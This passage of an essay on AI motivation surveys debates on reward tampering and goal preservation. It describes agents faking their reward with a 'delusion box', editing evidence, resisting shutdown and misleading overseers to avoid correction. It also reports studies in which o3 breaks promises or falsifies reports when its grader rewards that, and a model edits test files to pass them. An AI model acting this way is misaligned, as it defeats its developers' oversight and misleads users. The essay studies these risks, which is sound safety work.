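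Loosemore could reply that the nanny's goal was human happiness, not dopamine, and that people who scream in protest are plainly unhappy. This reply works only if the machine scores its plans using everything it knows about happiness, rather than a narrower measure that the programmers labelled "happiness". Even then, the machine might accept a few seconds of misery in exchange for the endless contentment it expected to follow. To reject the drip, it would have to value consent, either as part of happiness or separately.

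Bensinger also explained why programmers couldn't just tell a young machine to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them. They would have to write that instruction in code, for a machine that didn't yet understand good values, while their own understanding was incomplete. A slight error in their description would give the machine the wrong goal. A later superintelligence could write the instruction perfectly, but it would have no reason to unless the earlier code had already made it care. Bensinger accepted that someone might find code that made a machine care about its programmers' real intentions. He thought that finding it would amount to solving the Friendly AI problem, and that intelligence alone would not make a machine care.

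### Loosemore's answers in 2015

Loosemore (2015) presented a longer version of his argument on LessWrong in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In the discussion thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter called Furcas answered that the doctrine was not taken seriously. Furcas said that Yudkowsky's machine would change its beliefs when people protested, but that those beliefs would have little effect on its actions because Friendly AI was mostly about goals.

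Loosemore replied that he had spoken to Omohundro at the workshop where he delivered the 2014 paper. He said Omohundro "accepted without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in all the kinds of AI he and the others were discussing. The thread contains no statement from Omohundro. Even if Loosemore's account is accurate, Omohundro may have agreed only that such machines would follow their utility functions whatever their makers said, which Furcas also believed.

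Loosemore also said he had defined the doctrine simply to summarise what his opponents predicted. A machine follows the doctrine if it sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that its plan doesn't fit what the goal was supposed to mean. This definition makes it easy to show that Yudkowsky's machine follows the doctrine, but much harder to show that the machine contradicts itself, because it can act against what it knows without believing the opposite, as a smoker does who knows that smoking is harmful.

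A commenter noticed that Loosemore seemed to be describing two machines, one that does something foolish because it can't doubt its own conclusions and another that knows the action is foolish but is compelled to take it. Loosemore said he saw no substantial difference and had meant something close to the compelled machine. He blamed his opponents for not working out what such a machine would be thinking. Elsewhere in the discussion, he argued that by acting on its plan, the machine showed that it implicitly believed its planning engine was always right. But a machine that wants only dopamine can act on the plan without that belief, as long as it expects the drip to produce more dopamine than the alternatives.

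When pressed on whether anyone could build such a machine, Loosemore conceded that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get" the crazy behaviour he had criticised. He wasn't worried, because he expected these mechanisms to produce so much incoherent behaviour that no machine using them would ever become superintelligent. This engineering prediction is a weaker claim than that the scenarios are logically incoherent.

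Loosemore also denied any deep difference between final goals and derived ones. If a machine would correct only its derived goals, he suggested, designers could make friendliness one of them. When another commenter asked what the final goal would then be, he proposed a long, "vague and generous" statement that described friendliness and warned against going to extremes. The commenter thought this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore didn't think goals written as sentences would work anyway, and said it would be simpler to give no goal special status and rely on a mass of constraints.

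### A goal that the machine treats as evidence

Another commenter in the thread suggested that the fault was "value infallibility" rather than logical infallibility. A machine might admit errors of reasoning but never consider that its goal could be mistaken. No argument about true happiness would persuade a machine whose goal was to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of examples. But if its goal was to do whatever its programmers said would make people happy, it might be unsure what they meant, and they could persuade it that it had misunderstood.

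This suggests a test of Loosemore's argument. Suppose a machine's goal is to do what its makers meant by "make people happy". It thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that they meant high dopamine and a 1 per cent chance that they meant lives people would choose for themselves. The drip is worth 100 if they meant dopamine and −1,000 if they meant chosen lives. Ordinary help is worth 50 either way. The expected value of the drip is

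0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89

so the machine prefers it. Then the makers object. The machine judges that this objection is 100 times as likely if they meant chosen lives as it is if they meant dopamine. The odds in favour of dopamine fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 100, or slightly below even, and the expected value of the drip falls to about −453. A machine that simply wants high dopamine can learn exactly the same thing about its makers, but its scores stay the same.

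| Machine's goal | Drip, before the objection | Drip, after the objection | Ordinary help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise dopamine | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Do what the makers meant | 89 | −453 | 50 |

The uncertain machine would also have a reason to ask its makers what they meant before acting. Suppose asking reduces utility by 1 and would reveal their meaning with certainty. The machine would then choose the drip if they meant dopamine and ordinary help if they didn't, so the expected utility of asking first would be 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 − 1 = 98.5, which is higher than that of acting without asking. The machine wouldn't learn anything by rewiring its makers to say yes, because they would then say yes whatever they had originally meant.

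Loosemore's emphasis on fallibility makes sense for this machine. It has a belief about what its designers meant, the belief could be wrong, and their objection is evidence against it. But the machine responds well to the objection because its designers gave it a goal that refers to their intentions. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2001, when he suggested that a machine treat its programmers' description of Friendliness as evidence.

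The commenter who suggested "value infallibility" observed that if a machine can change its mind about what to value, its real fixed value is the process it uses to do so. In this design, if that process depends on what the makers say now rather than on what they originally meant, the machine again has a reason to rewire them. The possibilities it considers might also leave out what they really meant. If it considered only different kinds of brain chemistry, their objections might lead it to change the drug but not to ask for consent. Researchers faced similar problems in the mathematical work on agents that learn their utility functions.

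### Whether the machine would redesign itself

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore predicts that his opponents' machine would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, the kind of system he favoured. It would also make the checking code as secure as possible. In the 2015 version, the developers recruit the machine to help with its own redesign, and it recommends the change long before anyone gives it access to dopamine. It does this to avoid becoming unstable, not because it shares human values. In Loosemore's view, the checking code would then have final control over every plan, so even the worst-designed machine would become safe.

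A machine whose goal was to increase dopamine in human brains would have reason to repair its reasoning, since better reasoning would help it achieve that goal. It might well replace brittle logic with a network that took more context into account. But it would have no similar reason to replace the goal or to let the checking code veto its plans. If it expected the programmers to forbid the dopamine drip, it would see the veto as an obstacle. The redesign could therefore produce a machine that understood people much better but still tried just as hard to drug them.

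The prediction is more plausible while people still control the redesign. Engineers could ask a young machine whether its goal matched what they had meant, and an honest answer would let them correct it. But a machine that foresaw the correction might have a reason to mislead them. One commenter on Bensinger's post warned that a flawed design might seem to work while the machine was weaker than people and they occasionally corrected its mistakes, but that the corrections would give it a motive to hide how far its aims differed from theirs.

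Loosemore also predicted in 2014 that the same machine would declare itself logically bankrupt on its first day and "blow a logical fuse". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said that the contradiction would paralyse it before it became a threat, and that such designs would probably never reach human intelligence. A machine that can't function is safe for a different reason from one that has reformed itself, and neither result follows if the machine merely has a goal its makers regret.

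### Whether a bad goal would show early

Loosemore's best remaining argument, which he made in 2015, is that a machine that could ignore a gigantic inconsistency when planning the dopamine drip had probably been ignoring such inconsistencies for its "entire childhood". If so, it could hardly have become superintelligent.

This argument is persuasive about a machine that can't correct its reasoning. If the machine held false beliefs about electricity or bridges as stubbornly as the nanny sticks to the drip, it would keep failing, and its developers would notice. A bad goal needn't cause such failures. A machine whose goal is to raise people's dopamine can learn physics, medicine and psychology as well as any other, and while it is weak, the best way to pursue that goal may be to cook people good meals and tell them jokes.

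Some bad goals would still show up in testing, and developers could then fix them. Loosemore pointed out that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, whereas the disaster scenarios often describe machines without any. He also had reason to object to some of the institute's wording. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which Muehlhauser wrote for the institute, warned that even a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" could go awry and put people in jars. A machine that did this against their will would not be benevolent in any ordinary sense, so its designers would have failed to give it the motivation they intended.

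Bensinger's reply still answers the claim that intelligence would correct a bad goal by itself. It doesn't show how often engineers would build a machine whose goal stays separate from what it learns about their intentions. As one commenter complained in 2015, people on both sides drew conclusions about AI in general from assumptions about a particular architecture. Yudkowsky's supporters assumed a separate goal system that new knowledge could not alter, while Loosemore assumed a single system in which such knowledge would count against the machine's plan.

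## Reward maximisers and utility maximisers in the agent theory of 2011 and 2012

Loosemore and his critics argued about machines that neither side had specified in much detail. A few mathematical theorists avoided this problem by using equations to define each agent and exactly what it maximises. In 2011 and 2012 they concluded that an agent built to maximise reward would cheat its designers in ways that an agent with a different utility function would not.

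### AIXI

Their starting point was Hutter's AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to predict the results of each possible action, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon.

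Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal by this standard. No computer could run it, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Wang refused, for that sort of reason, to call it intelligent. The theorists still found it useful, because if an agent that reasons perfectly does something its designers would hate, the fault must lie in what it maximises.

### Dewey's three agents

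Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) compared three kinds of agent. Let h be the complete history of everything the agent does and observes up to the horizon. Let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now and follows its own rule afterwards. Each agent picks the action with the highest value V(a), but the three calculate V(a) differently.

Reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

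Observation-utility maximiser: V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × U(h)

Value learner: V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The reward maximiser follows AIXI's rule and adds up the rewards r₁ to r_m that it receives. Its designers can reward it for doing something useful, but only the rewards count towards its total. If it finds an easier way to get the same rewards, it will use that instead. Dewey concluded that such machines would "often work at cross-purposes to us".

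The observation-utility maximiser has a utility function U that scores the whole history directly. Like the machine that valued only paperclips, it usually gains nothing by switching to another function. However, its designers have to write U in advance, and Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie shows how badly that could go.

The designers of a value learner give it a set of candidate utility functions instead of a finished one, along with a rule for what counts as evidence about which candidate is right. It scores each history by averaging the candidates' scores, weighted by each candidate's probability given that history. *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that brings you a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether you are at home or at work, so the drone should update it when it learns where you are.

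Suppose a sandwich is worth 1 if it reaches you and 0 otherwise, and the drone estimates a 70 per cent chance that you are at home and a 30 per cent chance that you are at your office. Flying to your home has an expected score of 0.7, and flying to your office 0.3. If checking your calendar first lowers the score by 0.05 and shows for certain where you are, checking has an expected score of 0.95. The drone therefore has a reason to check, just as the machine that was unsure what its makers meant had a reason to ask them.

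The weakness is that h includes the drone's own actions. Suppose you are at work, where strong winds let only 60 per cent of deliveries succeed, compared with 95 per cent at your home. If the evidence rule trusts the calendar even after the drone has edited it, the drone can change the entry to "at home", score 0.95 instead of 0.6, and deliver the sandwich to an empty house. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some agents of this kind would have a motive to tamper and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that would not. The designers could also write a better evidence rule that ignores calendars the drone has edited, but they would have to anticipate every other way of tampering with the evidence.

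### The delusion box

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to take control of its reward channel, as the LessWrong page *Delusion Box* records. Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In their model, everything the agent observes passes through a device that at first changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram the device at any step to display anything. This "delusion box" stands for any way a real machine might interfere with its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its rewards.

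Consider a robot that collects litter in a park. A counter on its bin measures how much litter goes in at each step and sends the robot a reward. Honest work earns 0.6 a step. If the robot uses the box, the counter shows 1 at every step, but the robot collects nothing. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| What the robot adds up | Ten steps of work | Ten steps with the box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
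| Reward received | 6 | 10 | Box |
| Litter actually collected | 6 | 0 | Work |

The two robots can have exactly the same beliefs. Both know that the box makes the counter give a false reading, but only the second has a goal that concerns the litter itself.

Suppose the robot is unsure whether a box exists and gives it probability P. Using the box is then worth at least P × 1 per step. Honest work is worth at most P × 0.6 + (1 − P) × 1. This upper bound assumes that work could earn the full reward if there were no box. Using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71 per cent, and the robot may switch at a lower P. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

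They considered four kinds of agent:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward. It uses the box.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and sooner is better. It uses the box.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to show itself something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It does not consistently use the box.

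The goal-seeking agent has a utility function instead of a reward signal, but it can still prefer the box because the function depends only on what the agent observes. Suppose the litter robot's goal is a camera picture of a clean park. It could get that picture in eight steps by cleaning the park or in one step by using the box. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so the box is attractive even if the robot thinks there is only a 1 in 128 chance that it exists.

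The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is the negative of the probability of its history, so it prefers histories that it considered unlikely. If we set the probability of its history so far at 1, watching a fair coin has an expected utility of −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5. Watching a display it programmed itself scores −1, because it already knows what it will see. It can't learn anything about the outside world from the box.

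Ring and Orseau therefore suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. They judged an agent by whether it behaves as designed, not whether it is safe. Under the formula above, a coin toss is as interesting as any other event with two equally likely outcomes, and nothing in the formula would stop the agent from experimenting on people.

They also presented their seven main results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. The inequality for the reward maximiser comes close to a proof, given their assumptions. The result about knowledge is weaker, because it covers only an ideal version of the agent that already knows its true environment. They expected that a version still learning about its environment would behave similarly.

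### Why a deluded agent might still be dangerous

A reward maximiser that fakes its own reward may not be as harmless as a person in a drugged stupor. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a drug user, their agent can still reason and receive information about the world. It only has to falsify its reward, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to falsify their other observations, which blinds them.

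In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can alter it. In one simple case, the code can only be that of the original agent or of a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

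This is a special case, though Ring and Orseau thought the lesson was more general. The litter robot's owner will eventually notice the litter and come to unplug the robot. If the robot understands this, it has a reason to stop the owner, hide, or secure its power supply. Omohundro had predicted that agents with nearly any goal would protect themselves, and this robot has a reason to do so even though its goal concerns only a number.

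### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The robot that values collected litter avoids the box, but like the others, it can't observe the true state of the world directly. It receives only observations, which the box can falsify. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should first use its observations and actions to infer a model of its environment, and then calculate utility from the model.

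He thought people already do this. While he was writing, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. Their happiness mattered to him, and he judged it from his mental model, without a current observation. Films on television gave him false observations, but he used them to update his model of a make-believe world.

In the mathematical version, the agent chooses the program q that best explains its history, balancing how well each program predicts the history against its prior probability. The program has internal states, such as the amount of litter in the bin, which the agent may not observe. If z is a possible history of those states, the utility of a history h is

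u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the litter robot has set the box to display 1. According to its model, there is a 95 per cent chance that it collected nothing at that step and a 5 per cent chance that it collected 0.6. The utility of the step is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, whatever the counter shows. This works only because the history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, so the model can account for the robot having set the display itself.

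In the second of Hibbard's two small examples, a hidden switch is randomly set to on or off every four steps, and the agent earns 1 each time it predicts the setting correctly. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box, it can no longer see the switch and has to guess every time, for an average of 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

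In the first, more complicated example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes and must infer from two others. Hibbard proved that once the agent has learned the correct model, it will not use the box, because the box would make its inferences worse. He argued, but did not prove, that the agent would learn this model.

On his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard writes that the paper "solves the 'wireheading' problem", in which an agent directly stimulates its own reward system. He claims less in the paper, where he says that he demonstrates the approach by examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. The agents in the examples refuse the box because they need fresh information. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had finished learning would place no extra value on continuing to observe.

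Hibbard also proved that an agent would not choose to change its utility function if the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof supports Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims that agents preserve their goals, but Wang and Goertzel doubted that real machines would meet such conditions. It also applies to reward maximisers, so they would have no reason to turn themselves into a better kind of agent.

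### What the learned model has to contain

A chess program's designers can define its utility function in terms of the board because they know the rules of chess, but the designers of a general agent don't know what its model of the world will look like. Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a specification that the agent matches to its model later. In his example, the agent gets 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might include a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. During a training period, the agent follows a different utility function that makes it learn about the world. It then looks for the parts of its model that fit John Smith and his health.

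If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepted that the approach would not work in an arbitrary environment, but he expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable specifications. He assumed that suitable matching algorithms would exist and did not discuss their details.

Matching the specification to the wrong part of the model could be worse than not matching it at all. Before the litter robot discovers the box, the reading on its counter always agrees with the amount of litter in its bin, so it could match "litter collected" to the reading instead of the litter. If it does, it will use the box after all, even though its utility function is model-based. The smiley-face exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky had been about a similar mistake.

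Matches can also change as the agent learns, which raises Goertzel's worry again that a goal can keep its name while its meaning shifts. In a 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard conceded that his approach needs an accurate model, but said that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

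Hibbard knew that his theory ignored most of the limits that real machines face. He thought it would be very interesting to combine it with Wang's ideas about limited knowledge and resources. Like Wang, he said that nobody could guarantee how an agent would behave, because it might make a mistake or something else might corrupt its hardware.

### The Muehlhauser–Hibbard dialogue

Hibbard's paper was still under review when he began his dialogue with Muehlhauser in April 2012. He thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He argued that people are good at learning the values of those they spend a long time with, and that much more intelligent machines should be better at it. He also argued that AIXI's model of the world would include human values, because they are part of the world.

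Hibbard compared the problem to language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. He expected learning to work better for values too, since any summary a person could write down would be inaccurate. The success of language models has since confirmed his point about language.

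Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", much as Bensinger replied to Loosemore a year later. He compared getting the first superintelligent machine to act on human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He thought most of the difficulty lay in building a machine that could have such a goal at all, "as opposed to some kluge or reinforcement learner".

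This puzzled Hibbard, because Muehlhauser and Salamon had described AIXI as an important milestone towards AI, and AIXI is a reinforcement learner. Muehlhauser answered that reinforcement learning was an important advance but reinforcement learners "aren't capable of taking human-friendly goals", and quoted Dewey's argument in support. He added that nobody could build a Friendly AI from any other existing architecture either, and that this was why AI would be disastrous by default.

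The two disagreed less about this than it seemed. Hibbard also thought that rewards sent from the environment were a poor model of how real agents are motivated, and he cited the same papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau. But he believed a better definition of the utility function could avoid the problems described in those papers.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagreed more about what to put in the utility function. Hibbard argued that every reasonable person considers human extinction about as bad as anything could be, so any reasonable way of combining people's values should rule it out. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to humanity because it would end suffering. He also asked what counts as a human. If the definition left out people who had brain injuries or had heavily augmented their minds,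 a machine that protected "humans" might not protect them.

Hibbard amended his claim to say that extinction would receive *nearly* the lowest possible value. He said that people who prefer death are usually under duress, and that a powerful AI that shared human values would relieve it. This is a fair answer about what most people want, but it does not address Muehlhauser's question about definitions, which is the matching problem from Hibbard's own paper. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem, and attributed his and Muehlhauser's different levels of worry to different intuitions.

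### The opposite moral

Muehlhauser and Helm's argument and the builders' criticism of it both started from the premise that existing systems did not have the kind of utility function that the Friendly AI model described. When Muehlhauser and Helm discussed an advanced AI's goal system, they meant a future design with a utility function over states of affairs, and they wrote in a note that they did not have "today's reinforcement learning agents" in mind. They thought such an agent might hijack its own reward function. It might also never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.

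Builders such as Loosemore took this as a sign that the danger model described the wrong sort of machine. Muehlhauser was alarmed, because people might create a superintelligence from designs that could not hold a human-friendly goal. He saw the lack of a proper utility function as a defect that researchers had to fix before it was too late.

Ring and Orseau's results suggest that a reward maximiser isn't safe just because it has no preferences about the state of the world, since it may still defend itself against anyone who threatens its supply of reward. Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that a reward learner could protect itself. Their doubt applies to AIXI as Hutter defined it, which treats itself as outside its environment, but not to an agent that models its own code as changeable.

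Muehlhauser's conclusion also has a gap. Dewey's argument is about agents that maximise reward by definition, but an agent can learn from reward without pursuing it, as Bach's MicroPsi agents do with pleasure signals. Whether engineers can give a machine good goals by rewarding it depends on the goals it acquires during training, which can't be determined from the equations for AIXI.

### Whether training with rewards produces reward-seekers

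In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, made this objection at length in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was discussing methods that adjust a neural network after each reward to make it more likely to repeat what it did. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its habits of noticing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but if thoughts about the button never guided its behaviour, training has not strengthened them. The robot also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could turn it into something that no longer collects trash.

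Turner also rejected the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but it did not make that their main aim. He agreed that AIXI would kill everyone and then maximise its reward signal forever, but he saw no reason to think that real training produces anything like AIXI. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

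Turner later withdrew part of his case. He had assumed that a system would begin training with no information about reward, so other motives would form first. But language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat before anyone starts to reward them. In a follow-up essay, Turner says he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

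The follow-up also distinguishes two behaviours that people call "reward hacking". A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution to the task. A model that tampers with its grader to record a higher score is trying to increase the reward signal itself, like the robot with the delusion box. Turner thinks that researchers have seen a great many unintended solutions but almost no attempts to increase the reward signal itself.

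Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested what reward-trained models respond to. A model that acts to please its grader and a model that acts on its developers' wishes will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave one copy of a model false beliefs by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader favours one thing and the developers favour the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and compared how the two copies behaved.

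Telling a model what the grader wanted would have worked less well, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. Describing only the grader's preference also gave misleading results, because models inferred that other people shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training.

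They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

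In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

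In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Its gap was similarly large in a second test, where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had produced a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

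These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would be only a secondary motive for a trained model, at least for models like the late version of o3. They don't show that he was wrong about the delusion box. In terms of the litter robot, Højmark and colleagues found that the robot changes how it works when it comes to believe that the counter measures something different, but they did not test whether it would stop working and jam the counter. Turner's condition for conceding his prediction is stricter. A model must reliably choose reward over completing its task and must try to influence the reward signal itself.

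Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake. A model with some other final goal might please the grader to avoid being retrained, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of a machine protecting its goals. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Even so, the findings give Dewey's complaint about reward some support outside the theory of ideal agents, since a model can do what its grader rewards even when it believes its developers want the opposite.

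## Whether a system with no written utility function would still act as if it had one

Nobody wrote a utility function into o3, and most of the builders' designs don't contain one. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that any machine able to improve itself would come to act as if it had one. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, and he expected a clever machine to find and remove the inconsistencies. If he was right, the builders' choice of architecture would matter only until their machines had done this.

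### The money pump

In his 2008 talk to AGI researchers, Omohundro described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the agent is in Memphis with $100 and can pay a travel agent $1 for each move to another city.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis to Chicago | It prefers Chicago to Memphis | 99 |
| Chicago to New York | It prefers New York to Chicago | 98 |
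| New York to Memphis | It prefers Memphis to New York | 97 |

The agent is back where it began, has lost 3 dollars, and would accept the same offers again tomorrow. Economists call this a money pump. Even with nobody exploiting it, the agent could waste fuel by driving itself round the same circuit. An agent that gave each city a score could not get caught in this cycle. If Chicago scores higher than Memphis and New York scores higher than Chicago, then New York must score higher than Memphis, so the agent would refuse the third offer.

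Markets and natural selection also select against such mistakes, but only those a rival is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for every possible vulnerability and repair each one unless the repair took too many resources. Scoring its options would be an efficient way to do this. A machine with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare and more than 166 million sets of three, any of which could contain a circular preference (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Giving each option a score settles every comparison and makes circular preferences impossible.

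The argument doesn't determine what the repaired machine would prefer, because the traveller can break its circle by giving up any one of its three preferences, and each choice leaves it with a different favourite city. The repair also isn't always worth making. A machine as short of time as Wang's might sensibly put up with a circle that costs it 3 dollars a year. The pump works only against circular preferences, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires an agent to satisfy completeness, continuity and independence.

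### Whether any behaviour would count

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion was empty. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function, as long as the function can score whole histories of what the agent has observed and done. Take any rule for choosing actions and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the rule would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

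An agent that follows the rule scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" are therefore both perfect utility maximisers, but neither tends to seize resources or resist being unplugged. The traveller could also be maximising a utility function that gives its highest scores to histories with a lot of travel.

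The claim that a machine will act as if it had a utility function predicts nothing by itself. Predicting danger requires specifying what kind of function it will be. Shah noted that Omohundro's paper on AI drives assumes an AI has goals it tries to accomplish in the world. If it does, arguments about consistency describe how it should pursue them, but they can't show that it has any goals. Shah also questioned whether a slightly wrong function must lead to disaster. If the function scores each history separately, its only error might be giving too high a score to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe.

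One answer is to count only utility functions that are useful as descriptions. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but thought it missed a connection between consistency and goals. When a utility function helps us model a system, the system usually seems to be pursuing something. Describing AlphaGo as wanting to win helps us predict moves that nobody has yet seen, whereas the twitching robot's function only restates its program.

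Grace (2021) defended a weaker version of the original claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The pressure to be consistent can push a system towards pursuing outcomes more single-mindedly, though consistency doesn't guarantee goals. For example, a warehouse robot might have one routine that stacks boxes by the door and another that clears the doorway, so each undoes the other's work. If the robot notices that this drains its battery for nothing, both aims give it a reason to settle on a compromise, such as stacking the boxes along a wall. It will then steer towards a definite result, which it didn't do before. The twitching robot is under no such pressure, because it has no aim that greater consistency would serve.

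Training can push a machine the same way even if the machine never examines itself. If developers reward the warehouse robot for the number of boxes in place at the end of the day, versions that undo their own work score badly, and training weakens the habits responsible. This is a good reason to expect trained machines to pursue outcomes, but as Shah insisted, it depends on what developers reward and doesn't follow from intelligence alone. The argument also applies only to the kinds of waste that the training measures.

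Shah's objection does little to help the builders, because their machines have goals about outcomes. The NARS office robot's goal is to have the blinds open, a MicroPsi agent's is to get water, and Loosemore's machine was supposed to aim at human flourishing. Each machine would therefore have some reason to become more consistent, to avoid waste.

### Gaps in preferences

Another reply is that even a machine with goals could avoid waste without having a utility function. Suppose a woman can't decide between a flat by the sea and a cottage near her parents. If she were indifferent, adding 100 dollars to the flat would make her choose it. If she still can't decide when the 100 dollars is added to either option, she has a gap in her preferences. No pair of scores can represent this, because if the scores were equal, any bonus would decide the choice. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision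 theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life, although the standard theory treats people who have them as irrational.

A gap in her preferences can lose her money. She might swap the flat for the cottage, then swap the cottage back for the flat at a loss of 1,000 dollars, because she has no preference between the options in either trade. She would end up worse off than when she started. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley answered that an agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the flat, she would refuse to take it back with less money. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between keeping the cottage and making the second trade.

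Thornley wanted to use such gaps to design a capable machine that would shut down without resisting when someone pressed a button. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) presents the best case against relying on these gaps. It describes two friends sharing a pizza. They start with one topping and receive random offers to change it, and either friend can veto a change.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
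|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

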